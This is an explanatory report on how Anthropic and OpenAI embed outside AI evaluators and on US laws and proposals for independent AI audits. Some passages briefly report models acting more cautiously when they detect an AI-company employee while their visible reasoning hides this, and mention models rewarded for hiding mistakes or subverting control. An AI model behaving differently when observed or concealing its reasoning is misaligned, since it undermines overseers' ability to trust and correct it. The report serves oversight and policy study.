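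Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out what evaluators would need for their work to be credible. More than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it appeared, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number had passed 200 by October. They asked for five things:

- **Independence.** A developer should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should have full editorial control.
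- **Different viewpoints.** Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without a filter. A company could redact a report only to protect certain critical interests, such as trade secrets and public safety, and only for a limited time.
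- **Protection from retaliation.** A company should not be able to punish an evaluator for unflattering conclusions through lawsuits or the loss of funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.

Some signatories work for evaluators, including METR and Transluce, that have since reached agreements with the companies. These evaluators stood to gain from better access, but the conditions would also restrict them, because the first would require an evaluator to give up other significant business with the developers it assessed.

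At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but did not specify how evaluators should work or what they could publish.

### The dispute over publication

While the companies were making these promises, their negotiators were asking for more control than the public statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

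Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate account of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve new evaluators' reports until it knew them better. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it usually did, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

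These replies leave room for a good deal of control. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. If a finding rests on confidential evidence, the right to withhold that evidence can be almost as effective as a veto. For instance, an evaluator who concluded from training data that a company had accidentally rewarded its model for hiding mistakes might be free to publish that conclusion but not to explain it.

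The companies have reasons to worry that outside evaluators could expose their secrets. An evaluator who works at two rival developers might carry valuable knowledge from one to the other, even by accident. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

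The negotiators discussed two remedies. Company employees could watch the evaluators at work, but this might discourage other staff from speaking openly. Or a company could forbid its evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but evaluators would have fewer opportunities elsewhere if they fell out with the company.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

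METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its employees have office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can assess incidents and company practices as well as models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR keeps the team separate from its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

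Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is excessive. METR normally cannot see customer data, protected legal advice or the architecture (the detailed design) of Anthropic's models, though Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture when an assessment really needs it.

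Redactions can matter a great deal even when the evaluator has good terms, as they did three weeks later in METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence, but readers still had to trust METR's judgement. After the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR could not make that kind of disclosure independently.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. That is sensible with an unfamiliar partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic in its first report.

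Anthropic had announced its other main partner, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture described the same sum as an investment in AI safety, a much broader category. Neither description includes the amount Anthropic will pay Accenture for evaluations.

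### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI had not finished its plans when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators.

Defending its firing of three safety researchers, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's research leaders as describing "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. The leaders said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and declined to discuss the details of individual cases.

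The researchers called this a pretext. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes their letter, in which the three said that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

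Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence of a breach and the researchers cannot prove what its managers were thinking. An independent reviewer could compare the policy in force with records of what the three shared, and check how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR has not come true, since METR was among the evaluators OpenAI signed up in November.

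The dismissals could weaken embedded evaluation whatever the reason for them, because evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. If staff at OpenAI don't know which conversations with outsiders are safe, the cautious ones will say little. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing the rules on what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

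OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors for what it called a first phase. All four focus on whether its models do what their developers intend and whether its safeguards would catch any that don't.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. It will examine four claims: that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

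METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.) METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement.

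Transluce, a research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

The table sets out the main terms at both companies. A dash marks a term that public accounts leave unclear.

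| Evaluator | Duration | Systems open | Staff it may interview | Right to publish | Company's redaction right | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | — | Most tools open to Anthropic's risk teams | Staff encouraged to share freely | Yes, with no veto | Narrow categories, which METR may challenge publicly | None accepted |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | Material for one chapter of a risk report | — | Only with approval | Approval covers the whole text | — |
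| Accenture at Anthropic | — | Less than METR | — | More limited than METR's | — | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Those OpenAI selects | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence | — |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Records and versions of the model from one training run | Those OpenAI approves | Reports expected | Confidential information | None accepted |
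| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Selected models and alignment tests | Those OpenAI approves | No results on models used only internally | Confidential information | — |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Internal workings of models in training | Those OpenAI approves | Findings as work progresses | Confidential information | — |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has some useful protections. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

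Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the records. If it can't find the gap and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but it can't report that the tool was off. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as facts, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that nobody can document.

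### How the terms compare with the minimum conditions

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the five conditions. It falls short mainly on access to model architecture, because the signatories would let companies withhold only sensitive data about customers and other third parties. The signatories would let a company protect trade secrets by redacting the report, but not by restricting what the evaluator sees.

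OpenAI falls further short on access. Assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve its management before speaking to anyone else, according to NPR reporting relayed in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. They also have no access to the staff's Slack messages. An employee worried about a safety problem can't easily talk candidly and privately with an assessor if management must first approve or join the conversation.

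OpenAI does better at including different viewpoints, since it has chosen four organisations with different methods. But it has given them different subjects, so they will seldom check one another's answers. The assigned subjects also leave out some major dangers. For example, none of the four is assessing whether OpenAI's models could help someone make a biological weapon, though other testers may cover this. Anthropic has at least assigned that subject to SecureBio.

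Neither company's announced terms do much to protect evaluators from retaliation. An evaluator with its own funding can keep operating after an agreement ends, but one that a developer pays can lose its income as well as its access.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Korbak said OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks, which contradicted Altman's pledge to give them employee-like access. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised them that level of access, and nobody had a good answer. The three former employees have a quarrel with OpenAI, but they know from working there what its employees can see.

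Other critics had less at stake. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, called the access very narrow and said assessors needed unrestricted interviews to find a company's blind spots. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He still welcomed the pilot because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and acted voluntarily. Mother Jones was harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine. It disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

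OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Reports from the pilot may also reveal more than the terms suggest.

The critics are right about the pilot if Altman's words are taken at their plain meaning, because an employee does not need permission to message a colleague. The lack of standards explains why a company might start cautiously, but Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier despite the same lack. OpenAI could still keep the promise in a later phase.

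### How independent the evaluators are

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it free access to their models. Donors fund METR. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would harm it less than it would harm a small consultancy.

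David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, and other critics say METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the same AI safety movement. The criticism has some basis. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to Anthropic, recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Open Philanthropy also supports Redwood, METR's partner in the Hugging Face inquiry.

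METR criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and gave a higher estimate of the company's acceleration than Anthropic did, which suggests that these ties did not make it lenient. The ties may have a greater effect on which risks METR chooses to study. An organisation founded by people who worry about losing control of AI will probably look for signs of that before it looks for biased answers or addicted users. Other evaluators could study those harms if developers gave them access.

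Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic accepts that this arrangement is temporary and wants public or pooled money to fund evaluators in the long run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that made customers nervous about it could hurt Accenture's main business. Accenture's concern for its reputation may not prevent bias, since credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect and still favoured the companies that paid them.

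OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own, which suggests that it values its independence. But thezvi thinks Goodfire's work under the agreement looks like contract work for OpenAI, and a firm that helps debug a model is poorly placed to judge the result impartially.

All these organisations depend on developers for access, including those that take no money. METR lists its evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement", which was possible because anyone can download those models. It cannot test an unreleased Anthropic or OpenAI model this way. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if nobody says so, that they give something up for their privileged access.

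Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic could invite more people, but it would be harder to give them an examiner's authority, because bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot dismiss them.

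## Laws and proposals for independent AI audits

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside them, and either company can let its agreements with them lapse. Legislators, executives and researchers have proposed other ways to check AI developers, and a few of these proposals have become law. How well each one protects the public depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what standard the auditor applies, who sees the result, and what happens to a company that fails the audit.

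### California's two laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI assessment and auditing. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates an official status for organisations that assess AI risks. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency judges the applicants on expertise and independence. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a developer choose its verifier and pay it "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. Each verifier must report yearly to the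 agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but need not report what it found at any company.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and must describe any important gaps in the evidence they were given. They deliver the report to the company they audited, and the law does not require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general. The law sets no new penalty for a company that does badly in an audit.

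The registry does little to keep out competitors, because applicants pay a fee and describe their methods without having to pass an exam. It still resembles the occupational licences that Stigler described, which protect people already in a trade, and BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, backed an early version of the bill (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*).

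Legislators also relaxed a rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bans them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends. The law is stricter about movement in the other direction, and bars anyone who had an important role in the work under audit during the previous 12 months from joining the audit team.

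California may still require AI audits. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him in November 2026 on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems and whether to set a standard for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Legislators included audit requirements in earlier versions of at least four other AI bills, including SB 53, but later removed them.

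### The liability protection that did not survive

SB 813 began as a very different bill, which in March 2025 would have protected companies from most lawsuits over injuries or property damage if a private body had certified the AI system involved. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer.

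Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill and campaigned for it, hoped to become one of the certifiers. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. A certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been extremely valuable to developers, and the right to issue one would have been extremely valuable too. The committee also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lowered their standards to attract clients.

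Developers' trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed this version, as did consumer lawyers and children's advocates. The consumer groups objected to the protection from lawsuits, while the trade associations complained that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies. This makes it unlikely that AI companies as a group were behind the liability shield.

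McNerney soon agreed to weaken the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could challenge with evidence. The signed law omits that presumption too. A court may consider that a company had an audit, but the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

By July 2026 the bill, still sponsored by Fathom, had broader support. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists supporters including the Alliance for Secure AI, the Omidyar Network and Oakland Privacy. This version would have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to cover every use of AI, and TechNet objected to the higher level. The signed law has neither the commission nor the two levels. The Senate had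 passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and approved the final one 37 to 0.

These changes fit what the trade associations wanted and left the state with less control over the content of audits. But the Chamber's point about expertise was reasonable, and legislators may also have wanted to save money. State officials had estimated that an earlier version of the auditor registry alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

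### Yearly audits in Illinois

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. By July, Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, so the largest developers do not always oppose mandatory audits.

According to the Assembly committee, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must provide any material the auditor reasonably needs. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may read the report, and the developer must publish a short summary.

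The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and also writes the safety framework that the auditor checks it against. Even an honest auditor would therefore have to pass a company that followed a very permissive framework.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would make audits less performative.

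Mandatory audits may affect companies differently. A developer that already invites criticism may become more defensive once lawyers read every report. But if a developer would never have invited an auditor, there is no voluntary cooperation to lose, and even a minimal audit might reveal that it had ignored its own framework.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord asks for more layers of checking than the Illinois bill but has no legal force. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team test the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. The committee receives the auditor's reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord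 names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise of an independent audit in very different ways. One could hire a firm with no other business in AI and let it examine everything, while the other could hire the consultants who designed its safety controls and ask them to check a single product.

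Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that required accreditation, but her criticism of the text is correct. The gap is easy to fill, as AB 1405 does by banning auditors from evaluating their own work.

Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The accord leaves open the possibility that some of its terms will become law, but for now only a company's own board could hold it accountable for ignoring a damning audit.

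### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It separates two tasks that other schemes often combine. Every large developer would hire an auditor to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether following the framework would reduce catastrophic risk enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says the Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria.

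The second task would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audits, because a verifier could reject a framework that allowed dangerous releases even if the company had followed it. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

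In exchange, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. This could include the audits in Illinois. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the bill. The company may want outside verification, or it may accept it to get a single national rule. Its motive will be clearer if Representative Trahan finishes rewriting the bill to let states exceed the federal standard.

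An earlier draft, from June, would have protected the verifiers themselves from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That might encourage more organisations to become verifiers, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt a small evaluator. But verifiers would also have less to lose by approving a dangerous model.

Congress would also have to find enough verifiers. The June draft required audits twice a year. If ten developers each needed 20 specialists for two months per audit, the work would occupy about 67 people full-time. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team (interviewed by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

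Audit methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because the third-party audits it proposes would depend on methods "that do not yet exist". Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August 2026 Transluce reported that models answered more cautiously when they identified the user as an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer showed that they had done so.

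Trade associations cited the shortage of auditors and standards in opposing California's AB 1405, calling the field "virtually non-existent". This was nearly true, but the shortage is a poor reason to wait indefinitely, because few people will train as auditors while no law requires audits and few companies buy them. Congress could start with audits of simple facts and add judgements about catastrophic risk later.

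### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July 2026. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed a body that would test advanced models before release.

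FINRA, which is funded by its members, writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could send its own staff to audit every developer, so no developer would hire or dismiss its auditor. It could also pay better salaries than a government agency and change its tests quickly.

The companies could capture the new body itself. If three developers supplied most of its money, staff and technical advice, they could influence every test, whereas a company that hires its own auditor influences only its own audit. They could also get the body to adopt tests that they already pass and their rivals do not. Such tests would be closer to the entry barriers that worried Stigler than anything in California's or New York's laws.

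Brokers do not fully control FINRA, because the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. No US agency, including CAISI, has similar power over AI developers, so a body modeled on FINRA but run by those developers would lack government oversight. Congress could require the body's tests to have a public supervisor's approval and could give most seats on its board to people without ties to developers.

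Elon Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models. Rivals have the skills and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Every developer would also have to show its unreleased models to competitors.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private organisations. A government would decide what safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and check that its clients obeyed them. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

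Clark's position gives him an interest in the rules, but he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed. The idea also has a serious purpose, because officials struggle to keep up with AI and competing private regulators might find better and cheaper ways to make it safe.

Licensed regulators might also compete by being lenient. Suppose one regulator rejects 30 percent of the models it examines and another rejects 10 percent of equally risky ones. Developers will prefer the second, and the first will have to relax its standards or lose business. Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure.

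A government could stop this only if it could tell that the second regulator was missing real dangers. That is possible for frequent harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, because officials can count the victims. It is much harder for catastrophes, because every private regulator will appear to have succeeded until the first catastrophe happens. Regulatory markets are therefore better suited to the frequent harms of everyday AI products than to the rare, severe risks that most frontier AI laws cover.

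### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

Another way to prevent auditors from competing for clients is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool, to avoid repeating the mistakes of bond ratings. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding in a June 2026 policy framework.

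A small levy on developers could finance the fund. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1 percent of it, the fund would receive $100 million a year. A levy set by law would be safer than donations, because a donor could threaten to stop giving.

Pooled funding alone would not make evaluators independent. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator paid from a fund would have the same worry if each developer could still refuse it access. The successful experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat combined central payment with random assignment and rechecks. A similar system for AI would need an official to assign the evaluator and a law requiring the developer to give the evaluator access.

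If only four evaluators were qualified, a developer could cultivate good relations with all of them, even under random assignment. An official choosing at random might also send a biology specialist to examine a model whose main danger was hacking. The official could avoid this by listing the evaluators qualified for each subject and choosing at random from the relevant list.

### How much an audit should promise, and how much it should see

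An audit can range from a week with a finished model to permanent access to a company's systems, and customers and regulators may not know which kind they are relying on. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system. At the highest, auditors would check a company continuously, and thoroughly enough to catch deliberate deception.

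The levels would help with the weakness that Desai found in the White House Accord, because a company could no longer call a brief test and a deep investigation by the same name. They do not determine who should choose or pay the auditor, so a conflict of interest could still compromise an audit even if the auditor had excellent access.

Higher levels also increase the risk to a company's secrets. An auditor who can detect deception may need to see training methods, internal messages and perhaps the model's weights. A thief could then attack the auditor instead of the developer, as the theft of METR's key showed. Auditors could reduce this risk by working only on the developer's own computers, as they did at OpenAI in the summer, but the developer could then monitor what they examined, which might help it hide a problem.

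### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

All these schemes rely on auditors with official permission. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that researchers who find flaws without an invitation also need protection. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon may break the company's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour for people who follow rules of good conduct, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a way to share each report with other developers whose models may have the same problem.

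These researchers volunteer, so no company can select a friendly one. Many people with different interests could also find harms that a small group of specialists in catastrophic risk would overlook, such as bad advice to patients or teenagers.

However, a criminal could pretend to be a researcher, and a published jailbreak could help others misuse a model before its developer fixes the flaw. A safe harbour would need to exclude people who cause real damage and require researchers to warn the developer before publishing. It would not give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records, so uninvited testing can supplement an audit but could not have revealed what happened inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

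### Testing by the government

Governments can test models themselves instead of relying on private auditors. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal officials to examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

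The shorter period helps companies that are racing to release products, but the change alone does not show that they caused it. Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead. To find out whether companies influenced the change, investigators would need the drafts and the records of meetings held in the weeks between drafts.

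Taxpayers pay for this testing, and officials can use secret information that private auditors cannot see. But secrecy keeps the public from judging the tests. In a September letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework. The government could publish how long it tests each model and what powers it has without revealing the questions it uses to test knowledge of weapons.

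### The schemes compared

The table gives each scheme's answers to the five questions. "Open" means that the public proposals leave the matter undecided.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Standard | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Verifier's methods, under state criteria | No duty to disclose | No automatic penalty |
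| California's AB 1405 | Audited company | Audited company | Industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Audited company | No new penalty for the company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The act and the developer's own framework | State officials, with a public summary | Officials learn of it |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | None specified | Board committee | Board should see that it is fixed |
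| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed verifiers if it is very large | Probably the developer | Own framework, and its adequacy at the largest developers | Commerce Department, under the June draft | Possible suspension if the danger is imminent |
| FINRA-style body | The body | Probably its members | The body's tests | Open | Open |
| Regulatory markets | Developer, from licensed regulators | Developer | Private rules that meet public goals | Private regulator, under state supervision | Enforcement by the private regulator |
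| Pooled funding with assignment | Public official or fund | All developers, or taxpayers | Open | Open | Open |
| Uninvited researchers | Researchers themselves | Usually nobody | Rules of good conduct | Developer, then often the public | Developer decides what to fix |
| Federal testing | Government | Taxpayers | Partly secret tests | Government and developer | No power to block release |

Legislators have made the least progress on the last question. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. Of the schemes in the table that have reached a legislature or the White House, only the FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a dangerous release, and only in an emergency.

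In a June essay quoted by the Assembly committee, Dario Amodei proposed a stronger system, in which qualified third parties would test the most powerful models and the government would block or reverse a release if a model failed. He compared this with the way the FAA regulates aircraft. But as the 737 MAX showed, a regulator with that power also needs enough experts of its own to know when an audit is wrong.
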